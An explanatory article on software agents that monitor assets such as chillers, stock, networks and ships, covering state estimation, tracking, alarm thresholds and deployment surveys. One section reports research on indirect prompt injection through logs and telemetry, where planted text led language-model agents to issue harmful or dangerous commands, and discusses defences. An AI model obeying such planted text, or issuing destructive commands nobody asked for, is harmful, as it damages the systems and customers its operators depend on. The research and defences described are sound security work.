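# Autonomous agents that monitor assets and make tactical decisions: oversight and failure risks

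## What monitoring agents do and where they are used

A monitoring agent is software that observes assets, estimates their state, and chooses with some independence what to report or do about them. An asset is anything whose location, condition or quantity somebody needs to track, such as a pump, a pallet, a server, a ship or a building on a target list. A tactical decision is an immediate choice about a particular asset, such as stopping a pump or cutting a server off from the network, rather than a longer-term one, such as how many pumps to buy next year. Factories, warehouses, telephone companies, data centres and armed forces all have uses for monitoring agents. In each setting, the agent follows much the same cycle of observing, estimating, deciding and acting, then observing again to check whether the action worked.

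### A chiller, from sensor to repair

A chiller cools the water that circulates through a data centre's server halls to remove heat, and a second loop of condenser water carries that heat to cooling towers outdoors. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped the markets of CME Group, a large derivatives exchange, for more than ten hours. Fortune (2025) reported indoor temperatures above 100°F (38°C) despite frigid weather outside. Staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers ahead of a freeze, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The technical problems had begun about 12 hours before the outage, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), and the operator, CyrusOne, had told its clients about them,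 but this did not prevent the outage.

What a monitoring agent can notice depends on the sensors. The measurements and event messages that assets and sensors send automatically are called telemetry. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a test for maintenance agents built from the records of four real chillers and two air handling units. The records include 2.3 million sensor readings, such as the temperature of the returning water, the chiller's load as a percentage of full load, and the flow of condenser water. The test also includes 53 entries on how such machines fail and about 4,200 work orders (instructions to inspect, repair or replace an asset) spanning 11 years.

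A monitoring system uses telemetry to make a state estimate, which is its current best judgement of an asset's location or condition, with its uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chiller cools 50 litres of water a second from 12°C to 6°C. Cooling a litre of water by one degree means removing about 4.19 kilojoules, so the chiller removes 50 × 4.19 × 6, or roughly 1,257 kilowatts of heat. If it draws 210 kilowatts of electricity, its efficiency is 1,257 ÷ 210, or about 6.0. A month later the flow and temperatures are the same but it draws 252 kilowatts, so its efficiency has fallen to about 5.0. No sensor measures this efficiency. The system estimates it from other readings, and some of the uncertainty comes from the thermometers. If each can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the six-degree difference can be wrong by 0.4 degrees, or about 7%, so the 17% fall in efficiency is probably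 real.

Judging an asset's condition from its readings also takes some understanding of what the readings mean. One question in AssetOpsBench asks for a forecast of Chiller 9's energy consumption in a certain week. The power readings for the preceding days are all 0.0 because the chiller was not running. The right response is that the data cannot support a forecast, but an agent that treated the zeros as normal operating data would predict almost no consumption.

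Suppose the operator has set an alarm for whenever efficiency stays below 5.5 for an hour. The alarm goes off, but the cause could be scale in the condenser, lost refrigerant, a clogged strainer or a bad sensor. In the system that Patel and colleagues built, one agent fetches telemetry, another matches failure modes to the sensors that could detect them, a third analyses and forecasts time series, and a fourth reads the work orders, while a coordinating agent divides the question among them. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) gives examples of the questions, such as which failures of Chiller 6 could be detected from its supply temperature alone, and how to bundle repairs to Chiller 9 that fall within two weeks of each other. For the hypothetical chiller, an agent might find that condenser flow has dropped too, and that an old work order describes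 a clogged strainer in the same loop.

The agent could then propose moving the cooling load to a standby chiller and sending a technician to clean the strainer. Who makes the switch depends on the authority the operator has granted. Under approval before action, which many engineers call "human in the loop", the agent proposes and a person must consent. Under supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", the agent acts unless a person stops it. There are also finer grades of authority. The same software with the same diagnosis can work either way, and the difference matters most when nobody responds. If the duty engineer is busy elsewhere at three in the morning, an agent that needs approval leaves the faulty chiller running, while one supervised with a veto moves the load, whether or not that is the right decision.

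*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for industrial agents in general, with safeguards around the action. Software checks each proposal against operating limits and physical relationships, and holds any action that needs a person's authorization until it has a record of the approval. The command then passes through the equipment's own interlocks, which are built-in conditions that block unsafe operations. After the repair, the agent compares the machine's behaviour with its earlier condition and stores the outcome. If the strainer was the problem, the invented chiller's efficiency rises back towards 6.0. If it stays at 5.0, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

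### Thresholds, trained models and language-model agents

The cycle can run on very different kinds of automation. The simplest is a fixed threshold, where a person sets a limit and the software responds whenever a reading crosses it. *Manage Liquid-Cooled AI Factories with NVIDIA Mission Control* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes leak policies in NVIDIA's own data-centre software. The customer decides in advance how the software should respond to a leak, based on its location and the number of devices affected, using templates that range from a single device to the whole building. When a leak sensor triggers, the software may stop computing jobs, isolate machines, and control power circuits and cooling valves, all without needing to reason about the leak.

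A trained statistical model replaces the handwritten limit with a pattern learned from past data. For a chiller, it might learn how much power goes with each combination of load, flow and outdoor temperature, and flag 252 kilowatts as unusual on a mild day but not on a hot one. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa (2026) note in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* that, for this to work, the data in service should have the same statistical distribution as the training data. Data from a chiller may no longer meet this condition after its compressor is replaced.

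A language-model agent does not need a fixed sequence of steps. Given an alarm, it chooses which records to query and which tools to run, reads the results, and chooses again. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic's description of Claude agents that each watch one component of an internal software system, searching telemetry and logs for anything strange. Anthropic's engineers write that these agents catch subtle and novel problems that ordinary alerts miss, though the engineers have kept those alerts. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at observing logs but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation.

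Working systems often combine several kinds of monitoring. Congdon built a prototype in which an agent reads a service's code and proposes what to monitor, ordinary fixed software carries out that plan, and an agent investigates whatever the software flags before passing it to a person. He found that this gave cleaner signals than an agent working in a continuous loop and used much less computing. ControlRooms, a vendor to chemical plants, announced a product in September 2026 that adds a learned model of normal plant behaviour and four agents to the plant's existing alarm limits. The claim that it finds problems before conventional alarms fire comes from ControlRooms itself.

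The best kind of monitoring agent depends partly on the size of the asset it monitors. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa compared rules, physical or logical models of the equipment, classical machine learning and language models for finding faults in heating and cooling systems, counting both the energy the software uses and the energy it saves. Low-energy machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did best in smaller buildings. Language models with extra training for the task did best in larger ones, where catching a fault is more valuable. The comparison is a simulation based on performance figures from earlier papers, so it is better for understanding the trade-off than for predicting the result in any particular building.

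The sophistication of monitoring software doesn't determine how much it is allowed to do. The NVIDIA leak policy is a set of fixed rules, yet it can shut down machines. *How NVIDIA Uses AI Agents to Streamline AI Factory Operations* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes more sophisticated agents, built on language models, that trace failures across computing, network, hardware and scheduling in the company's own clusters. These agents investigate with read-only access and give recommendations to engineers, who can review the evidence before acting.

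### Stock, networks and military objects

In stock control, the asset is a quantity of goods, and the telemetry is a record of scans, deliveries and shipments. The state estimate is the number of items on the shelves, and the tactical decision is usually whether to reorder. A warehouse that uses 12 pallets a day, waits five days for a delivery and keeps 20 pallets in reserve should reorder when stock falls to 12 × 5 + 20, or 80. If the record shows 90 pallets but the shelves hold only 50, the agent won't reorder, and the shelves will be empty in just over four days, before a new order could arrive. Ren and colleagues describe agents that look for such shortages and compare ways of buying. They note that a change in purchasing may need to be checked against production schedules, inventory limits and financial approval rules. A wrong order costs money, either because surplus goods tie up cash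 and space or because a production line stops for lack of a part.

In network operations, agents monitor servers, radio masts and connections. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes a system that Ericsson supplied to NBN Co, the Australian broadband operator, to deal with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless service. Ericsson says the system monitors performance, predicts the degradation, isolates its cause, and then generates and carries out a fix, without human intervention in its standard workflow. It can also undo the fix automatically. A wrong action can cut off the customers it was meant to help. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that New Relic, a vendor of monitoring software, puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour.

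Military tracking systems follow ships, aircraft, vehicles and buildings using radar returns, images and intercepted signals. Much of the estimation involves deciding whether observations made at different times come from the same object. The record that links these observations is called a track. The tactical decision may be to keep a camera on the object or to nominate it as a target. US forces use software such as the Maven Smart System for target nomination. A wrong action can kill people who were never lawful targets, and it cannot be undone.

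### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Data centre operators are much more willing to take advice from AI than to let it act. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators in April and May which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI system to make. Seventy-one per cent would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, and 65% would trust it with predictive maintenance. Only 31% would let it set parameters such as cooling temperatures within predefined ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. These figures measure willingness rather than actual use, and the question did not specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues write that many operators moved in 2026 from theoretical discussion of generative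 AI to "early real-world experimentation", and that few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres.

In a separate survey in January and February, the Uptime Institute (2026) found that 38% of data-centre vendors offered no AI features and had no plans to. Three in four vendors said that worries about data quality made at least some customers hesitate. This seems inconsistent with the operators' survey, where more than 90% on average were very or mostly confident in their own operational data.

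The boldest claims about agents that act come from the companies that sell them. Honeywell says its Forge Cognition platform can autonomously coordinate actions across building systems, and *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) mentions a pilot at an NVIDIA campus. NeuBird, which sells agents for cloud operations, says its agent can take charge of an incident and roll out a security patch within seconds, under the customer's policies and approvals. A company executive made that claim in sponsored event coverage by Stevens (2026), *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*.

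Surveys of customers show more caution. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reports research by the vendor Riverbed in which 90% of IT managers and technology leaders wanted agents to power autonomous operations within two years. One organisation in five already ran automated operations, and 77% of respondents said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports an August survey in which VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members about agents that change live software or systems. In that survey, 27% let some low-risk agents make such changes without human review, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human review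 rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups, so differences between them may explain part of the rise.

Telephone companies have gone furthest in letting software act, but only in narrow jobs. TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from 0 to 5. At Level 4, the system handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution, while people still help to set the goal. The grade applies to one defined job in one part of a network. TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, Telecoms Tech News reports. T-Mobile's technology chief said its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

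Whole companies are much less advanced, and counts of their levels disagree. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, whereas Accenture, a consultancy, found 79% still at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum itself considers its scoring tool too subjective, so neither count deserves much weight as a precise measure. TeckNexus, a research firm that tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed human review from exception handling.

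## Keeping an accurate record of each asset

A monitoring agent acts on its record of an asset, which can become inaccurate because sensors report only at intervals and with errors. Between reports, a vehicle moves, a pump wears, and customers take goods off a shelf. The agent needs a way to combine old estimates with new reports, and its operators need checks for the errors that this method can't catch.

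### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard method for combining an estimate with a new measurement, and engineers use it in fields such as radar tracking and navigation. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) divides it into a prediction made without new data and a correction made once a measurement arrives. The filter stores an estimate and its variance, a measure of uncertainty whose square root is the standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within two standard deviations of the estimate about 95% of the time.

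Suppose a system estimates that a vehicle is at the 100 km mark on a road, with a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2 km. The vehicle was parked at the time but may have moved in either direction since. The system therefore leaves the estimate at 100 and adds 1 to the variance for every hour without a report. After five hours the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3 km. (For a vehicle with a known speed, the prediction would move the estimate along the road as well.)

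A sensor whose own variance is 3 now reports the vehicle at 106 km. The correction takes three steps:

- gain = 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.75
- new estimate = 100 + 0.75 × (106 − 100) = 104.5 km
- new variance = (1 − 0.75) × 9 = 2.25

The gain is the fraction of the distance between the prediction and the report that the estimate moves towards the report. It is high here because the prediction's variance, 9, was three times the sensor's, 3. The new variance is lower than both because the estimate combines information from the two sources. The system can then discard the report, because the next update needs only the latest estimate and its variance.

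The weak point is the choice of variances, which engineers usually tune by trial. Chiani and colleagues warn that a filter may respond slowly, or lose track of the true state, if its designers underestimate how much the asset can change between reports or overestimate the sensor's noise. If the designers allow for too much change, the estimate jumps with every noisy reading.

### Testing whether a report belongs to the record

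Before making the correction, the system should check that the report at 106 km plausibly came from this vehicle. The usual test, called gating, divides the squared difference between report and prediction by the total variance. Here the result is 36 ÷ 12 = 3. If the filter's assumptions hold and the report is genuine, this figure follows a chi-squared distribution and is below 3.84 in 95% of cases. Using 3.84 as the cutoff, the system accepts this report, as it would any report within about 6.8 km of its prediction.

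Suppose the software fails to increase the variance as the record ages, so it is still 4 after five hours. The same report gives 36 ÷ 7, or 5.1, and the system rejects it even though it is correct. The estimate stays at 100 km. If the vehicle drives on to 108 km and the sensor reports that position, the figure is 64 ÷ 7, or 9.1, and the system rejects that report too. The system has lost the vehicle, but its record still shows a standard deviation of 2 km. The main sign of trouble is the series of rejected reports, so it helps to keep them and check whether consecutive ones agree with one another.

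Even a perfect filter rejects one correct report in 20 at the 95% limit. A 99% limit, which is 6.63 for a single measurement, would have accepted the report that scored 5.1, but it would also accept more reports from other vehicles.

Engineers often check a filter's health by averaging the test figure over time and comparing it with its expected value, which is 1 for a single measurement. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this comparison is wrong for reports that have passed the gate, because the gate has removed the largest values. With a limit of 3.84, the accepted reports from a perfect filter average about 0.76. An engineer expecting 1 might conclude that the variances were too large and reduce them, which would narrow the gate and reject more of the correct reports.

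### Telling similar objects apart

When several objects are close together, a report may pass the gate for more than one track. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes three common ways of matching reports to tracks. The simplest is global nearest neighbour, which scores every possible pairing and chooses the combination with the best total score.

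Using the figure from the gating test as the score for matching reports to tracks favours tracks with uncertain positions. Suppose nobody has seen the first vehicle for 29 hours, so its variance has grown from 4 to 33, while a second vehicle has an estimate of 103 km and a variance of 1. The sensor reports something at 106 km. The figure is 36 ÷ 36 = 1 for the first vehicle and 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 for the second, so the system assigns the report to the first vehicle, although the second one's estimate is both closer and more certain. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) derives a better score from the probabilities of the possible matches. The simplest form of this score adds the natural logarithm of the total variance to the original figure. The scores become 4.6 for the first vehicle and 3.6 for the second, so the system correctly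 assigns the report to the second vehicle, which has the lower score.

The report is only about 1.6 times as likely to have come from the second vehicle as from the first, so a firm assignment would often be wrong. Probabilistic data association instead uses the report to update both tracks, with weights of roughly 62% for the second vehicle and 38% for the first, and increases the tracks' variances to reflect the ambiguity. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories and drops the unlikely ones as later reports arrive. Both methods need more computing than nearest neighbour, and Gammelli and colleagues recommend them for crowded or ambiguous scenes.

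If two tracks swap identities, position tests may never reveal it, because each track still follows a real object and has a small variance. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who cross paths, and suggest adding a comparison of appearance, such as clothing colour, to the matching score. The equivalent for equipment is a serial number. If technicians exchange two pumps during a repair and nobody updates the register, it will list each pump with the other's maintenance history until someone checks the serial numbers.

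Duplicate tracks make one object appear as two. A tracker can reduce them by confirming a new track only after several matching reports, and by merging tracks that persistently overlap. It also needs a time limit for keeping tracks that have stopped receiving reports. If it deletes a track too soon, the same object gets a new identity when it reappears, but keeping tracks too long fills the record with objects that have left.

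Duplicate evidence can be hard to notice. If two independent feeds each place a vehicle with a variance of 3, combining them gives a variance of 1.5. If one feed copies the other, the true variance is still 3, but a system that treats them as independent will calculate 1.5. It will then be overconfident and may reject correct reports. This can easily happen when two databases draw on the same sensor. Gammelli and colleagues recommend covariance intersection when nobody knows how far two sources overlap. In this example, it would leave the variance at 3. The method is too cautious when the sources are independent, but it doesn't make the system overconfident when they overlap.

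### Old and late data

Data age is the time since a record was last checked against the world. The vehicle example shows how to set a limit on it. If a decision requires the vehicle's position to within 5 km with about 95% confidence, the standard deviation can be at most 2.5 km, which is a variance of 6.25 km². The variance starts at 4 km² and grows by 1 km² an hour, so it reaches that limit after two and a quarter hours. The agent should then get a new observation before acting.

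Different facts about an asset go out of date at different rates. A building stays where it is, but its use can change without anyone updating its database entry. This is the concern about old data in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The date on a record can also be misleading, because copying the record to a new database may give it the date of the copy even if nobody has looked at the asset for years. A separate field for the date of the last observation prevents this confusion.

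The same distinction applies over seconds and minutes. If a report takes two minutes to arrive from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, the vehicle has moved 2 km since the measurement. Gammelli and colleagues advise using the time of measurement rather than the time of arrival, and keeping a short history of past estimates. When a late report arrives, the system goes back to the moment of measurement, corrects its estimate, and recalculates every later one. In one of their examples, satellite positions arrive 300 milliseconds late and the system keeps one second of history. The system can discard a report older than the stored history, or use it with a larger variance.

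### Faulty sensors and misleading zeros

A faulty sensor can produce the same readings as a faulty machine. If the thermometer on the warm side of the chiller in the earlier example starts to read one degree low, the measured temperature difference shrinks from six degrees to five, and the calculated efficiency falls from 6.0 to 5.0, the same drop that was treated as a sign of a real fault in that example.

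A second measurement can distinguish between the two explanations. The condenser water carries away both the heat from the server halls and the electrical power that the chiller uses. For the healthy chiller, that comes to 1,257 + 210, or 1,467 kilowatts. If sensors on the condenser loop still show about 1,467 kilowatts, the fault is probably in the thermometer rather than the chiller.

Gammelli and colleagues describe a more general version of this check. The system runs the gating test separately for each sensor and tracks the average result. A slow rise suggests that the sensor is drifting. The system can then give that sensor a larger variance, so that its readings count for less, or estimate the sensor's error along with the asset's state. Either approach works best when there are other sensors to compare against. With only one thermometer, it may be impossible to tell a steady drift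 from a real change in temperature.

Zero readings need a separate check because they can have several causes. In AssetOpsBench, power readings of 0.0 from Chiller 9 meant the machine was off, but a broken meter or a lost connection can produce the same number. Suppose a chiller draws 210 kilowatts on four days of a week and is off for the other three. Its average is 120 kilowatts, although it never ran at that level, and a model that treats 120 as normal will flag every day the chiller runs as unusual. The remedy is to store "off", "no data" and "measured zero" as different values, and to compare power readings with a separate signal that shows whether the machine is running.

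### Stock records that differ from the shelf

Errors in stock records are common even without any intent to deceive. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. The records were off by an average of five units per product, or 35% of the average number on the shelf. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in errors, compared with 26.4% for differences between product categories, so badly run stores do not explain much of the problem.

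Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) found almost the same figure in a newer audit, *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*. About 65% of the roughly 24,000 products they studied in 11 British grocery stores had wrong records. The typical error was four units when the shelf held more than the record showed, and three when it held less. Errors were more common for perishable goods and for products that staff restocked often, perhaps because staff can make a mistake each time they handle a product. Products on promotion had fewer errors.

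Other retailers do better or worse. Rekik and colleagues cite an American clothing retailer with about 80% of its records correct, and a global retailer whose stores had between 20% and 70% of their records wrong. Part of the difference may come from how people define an error. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025) interviewed 25 retail executives for *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies* and found little agreement on what counts as an accurate record. A shop that sells hundreds of cans of beans, for example, might not count five missing cans as an error.

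The direction of an error often matters more than its size. If the record is too low, the system orders goods it doesn't need, but if it is too high, the system may not order at all, as in the earlier warehouse example. In the worst case, the shelf is empty, so nothing sells and the record never changes, which researchers call inventory freezing. Yet Glock and colleagues found that only 9 of the 47 uses of error measures in earlier research showed the direction of the error.

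Rekik and colleagues also tested whether correcting the records raises sales. They compared a pair of matched stores before and after a full stock count, and estimated that the count raised sales by about 11% over the following two months. All of the increase came from products whose records had been too high, which fits the explanation that frozen products came back on sale. The size of the effect is less certain because the estimate comes from one pair of stores, and the counting team tidied the shop and returned misplaced goods before counting. DeHoratius and Raman had earlier estimated by simulation that freezing costs about 1% of sales, which they considered a lower bound.

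Counting everything is expensive, but noticing which products have stopped selling can help staff decide what to check. Suppose a product sells once a day on average, the record shows stock, and there is a 10% chance that the shelf is empty. If sales arrive at random, a stocked shelf would go three days without a sale about 5% of the time, and an empty shelf always would. After three days without a sale, the chance that the shelf is empty is therefore 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%, which is high enough to justify sending someone to check. Rekik and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment that used runs of zero sales to trigger checks on eight products, which increased sales.

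Radio tags on goods also reduce errors, though they don't eliminate them. Automatic corrections deserve some suspicion. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility, which found that procedures for correcting discrepancies had caused around 80% of them. An agent with permission to edit stock records could make the same kind of mistake much faster. Recording the old value, the new value and the reason for each change at least makes such mistakes reversible.

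### False positions and satellite interference

The checks so far assume that errors are accidental, but ships' position data can also be falsified deliberately. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and anyone with a receiver can use these messages to build tracks. The position comes from the ship's own equipment, so there is no guarantee that it is true. MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026) describes a Chinese research vessel that stayed in the Bashi Channel, inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, for several days in September 2026 while its AIS signal placed it elsewhere.

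A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to. Jamming blocks reception of the satellite signals a ship uses to navigate, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reported in November that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was targeting navigation systems on up to 1,000 ships a day. Shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

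Counts of traffic through the strait show how incomplete tracking data may be in these conditions. In September, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) reported single-digit numbers of ships from independent tracking data, but about 30 transits a day from US naval data. The gap remained in November, when the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) put the tracking figure between single and low double digits, and US-assisted transits alone at about 34 a day. Ships that had switched off their transmitters may account for some of the difference. An agent that assumed there was no ship wherever it received no signal would have missed many of them.

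A Kalman filter offers partial protection. It will reject a sudden jump that no ship could make, such as 200 km in an hour, but it may accept a false position that changes gradually. A source that does not depend on the ship's own report, such as radar or a satellite image, is a stronger check. The agent can also compare ships, because if many of them appear to jump at the same moment, interference is a much better explanation than movement. When the agent suspects interference, it can ignore the reported positions and let the variance grow, so that the record shows how uncertain the position is. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes using existing communication satellites and mobile-phone masts as a backup for satellite navigation.

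### Misleading text in logs

Agents built on language models read logs as text, and logs often include words from outside the organisation, such as what a user typed just before an error. A model may mistake these words for a fact about the system or an instruction to follow. Security researchers call exploiting this weakness deliberately indirect prompt injection.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed that outsiders with no prior knowledge of a system could plant misleading telemetry and steer its IT-operations agents into harmful repairs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) measured how often this kind of attack works by giving eight models 32 logs containing planted commands, five times each, and telling them they could investigate and fix problems. Models issued the planted command word for word in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B)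 of trials. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran.

A model could recognise an attack and still act dangerously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials and never copied its command, but in 19% of trials it issued some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. Some models also issued dangerous commands when there was no attack. Llama did so 44% of the time on harmless logs, a few of which described repairs that somebody had already completed. Shah wrote the planted texts by hand and gave the agents unusually broad tools, so his rates are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast for a well-restricted system.

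Microsoft's filter for incoming text caught only one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Shah got better results by telling the models to report their findings without carrying out fixes. Seven of the eight then issued planted commands in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%.

Researchers disagree on how well cleaning the logs works. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that removes untrusted content from telemetry, and report that it reliably blocked their attacks without harming the agents' normal performance. It relies on telemetry having a regular structure in which text from users plays little part. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found more modest gains for models that help security analysts. Planted text succeeded in 26.6% of trials on average with a simple prompt, 17.3% with a more structured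 prompt, 13.2% with cleaned logs, and 11.8% when the researchers also restricted the form of the model's answers. A success could mean that the model recommended no action on a confirmed attack. Security work may be harder to protect in this way because analysts often need to see the suspicious text.

Cleaning text doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the numbers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events each source sent with the events that arrived, which can reveal loss or tampering in transit. It also recommends checking whether a single source dominates a result, such as one customer account that supplies 90% of the failure reports about a tool. Operators should also audit changes to the rules that define success and failure, because an attacker who can edit those rules can change the results without changing the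 data.

Shah's main recommendations apply even when the attack goes undetected. An agent that can only read logs can't carry out a planted command, however persuasive the text. Where an agent needs to make changes, he recommends that a person confirm each one and that separate software check the proposed command against a list of allowed commands. These measures limit the damage from a false record but don't correct the record. A read-only agent can still pass a planted explanation on to an engineer, who then needs other evidence, such as a reading from a different sensor, to find out what happened.

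## Deciding when a reading should raise an alarm

Even with an accurate record, an agent has to decide which readings deserve someone's attention. If it sets its limit too low, staff spend their time on healthy machines, but if too high, faults develop unnoticed. The best limit depends on the quality of the sensor, how rare the fault is, and how much a response would cost.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

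The detection rate is the share of faults that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy machines that raise one. Engineers can measure both rates in a test, but precision, the share of alarms that are true, also depends on how common the fault is among the machines in service.

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 machines, of which 10 are developing a fault. Its detector catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy machines. One check of the whole fleet gives, on average:

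- true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms = 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- precision = 9.5 ÷ 209.3 = 4.5%

More than 95% of the 209 alarms are false, although the detector is right about 98% of the machines. Many people expect a much smaller share to be false because they overlook how rare the fault is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. The lack of an alarm is much more reliable, since only about one in 20,000 machines without an alarm has the fault.

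Catching every fault would raise precision only to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed the same effect for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion on this network needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred. A few reached one in a thousand, which would give a precision of about 2% on Axelsson's network.

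The same detector's alarms are more likely to be correct where faults are more common. If 100 of the 10,000 machines were faulty, its precision would be 32%. An agent can therefore take an alarm from a worn pump more seriously than the same alarm from a new one. Plevris (2024), in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, adds that rare damage makes detectors harder to train, because few pictures of bridges and buildings show damage.

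### When an alarm justifies action

Whether a 4.5% chance of a fault is worth acting on depends on the cost of the action. Let p be the probability of a fault, L the loss that the action would prevent, and C the cost of the action. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whether or not there is a fault. Acting is therefore better when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C ÷ L.

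Suppose a faulty machine will cause a preventable loss of $50,000. An inspection costs $500, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1%. A shutdown costs $20,000 in lost production, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. At a 4.5% probability of a fault, the same alarm justifies an inspection but not a shutdown. Inspecting all 209 machines would cost about $105,000 and prevent $475,000 in losses, while shutting them all down would cost about $4.2 million to prevent the same losses.

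An inspection can also provide the evidence for a shutdown. If it is as accurate as the detector and makes independent errors, a positive result raises the probability of a fault from 4.5% to 69%, well above the 40% threshold. (Whether the agent may then stop the machine without asking anyone is a separate question.)

The loss in this rule includes only what the action would prevent. If inspectors miss one fault in five, inspecting a faulty asset prevents an average loss of $40,000, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. Using the rule also requires putting a price on each outcome, and those prices are hard to agree on when a failure could injure someone.

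Precision is an average over all alarms, so it can mislead when the agent knows the actual reading. Suppose the detector measures vibration in standard deviations above the healthy average. Readings from healthy and faulty machines follow bell curves with the same spread, but the faulty ones average 3.7. A limit of 2.05 gives the detection and false-alarm rates used above. Yet a machine that reads exactly 2.05 has only a 0.2% chance of being faulty, which is too low to justify an inspection. The chance reaches about 1% at 2.5, so that is a better limit for inspections. If there is no time to inspect, a shutdown becomes worthwhile at about 3.6.

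Raising the inspection limit from 2.05 to 2.5 cuts alarms from 209 to 71, but the detector misses an average of 1.2 faults instead of 0.5. The combined cost of inspections and missed faults still falls, from about $130,000 to $93,000. If a missed fault cost ten times as much, a lower limit would be better.

Another choice is to wait for more evidence, which makes sense if the fault develops slowly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer security, where responding to every signal is expensive but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

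### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one check can produce many false alarms when an agent checks often. If a healthy machine's readings are normally distributed, 4.55% of them fall more than two standard deviations from the average. An agent that uses this limit and checks every minute would raise about 65 false alarms a day (1,440 × 0.0455), assuming the checks are independent. A limit of three standard deviations gives one false alarm every 370 readings on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, or about four a day. For a fleet of 10,000 machines with one sensor each, that is still about 39,000 a day. Cutting the fleet's total to one a day would take a limit of about 5.4 standard deviations, and real readings may not be normally distributed that far from the average.

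Readings taken a minute apart are rarely independent, since a machine that was warm a minute ago is probably still warm. This correlation groups the readings outside the limit into longer runs, but their average number is still 65 a day if the overall spread of the readings is the same. If each run lasts 13 minutes on average, there are five runs a day, and an agent that raises one alarm per run raises five false alarms a day.

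Waiting for several bad readings in a row also helps less when successive readings are correlated. If they were independent, three in a row would fall outside the limit by chance only about once a week. But when runs of bad readings average 13 minutes, many last long enough to raise an alarm anyway. If readings are also correlated between machines, many alarms can go off at once, as when a hot afternoon pushes hundreds of cooling units past their limits.

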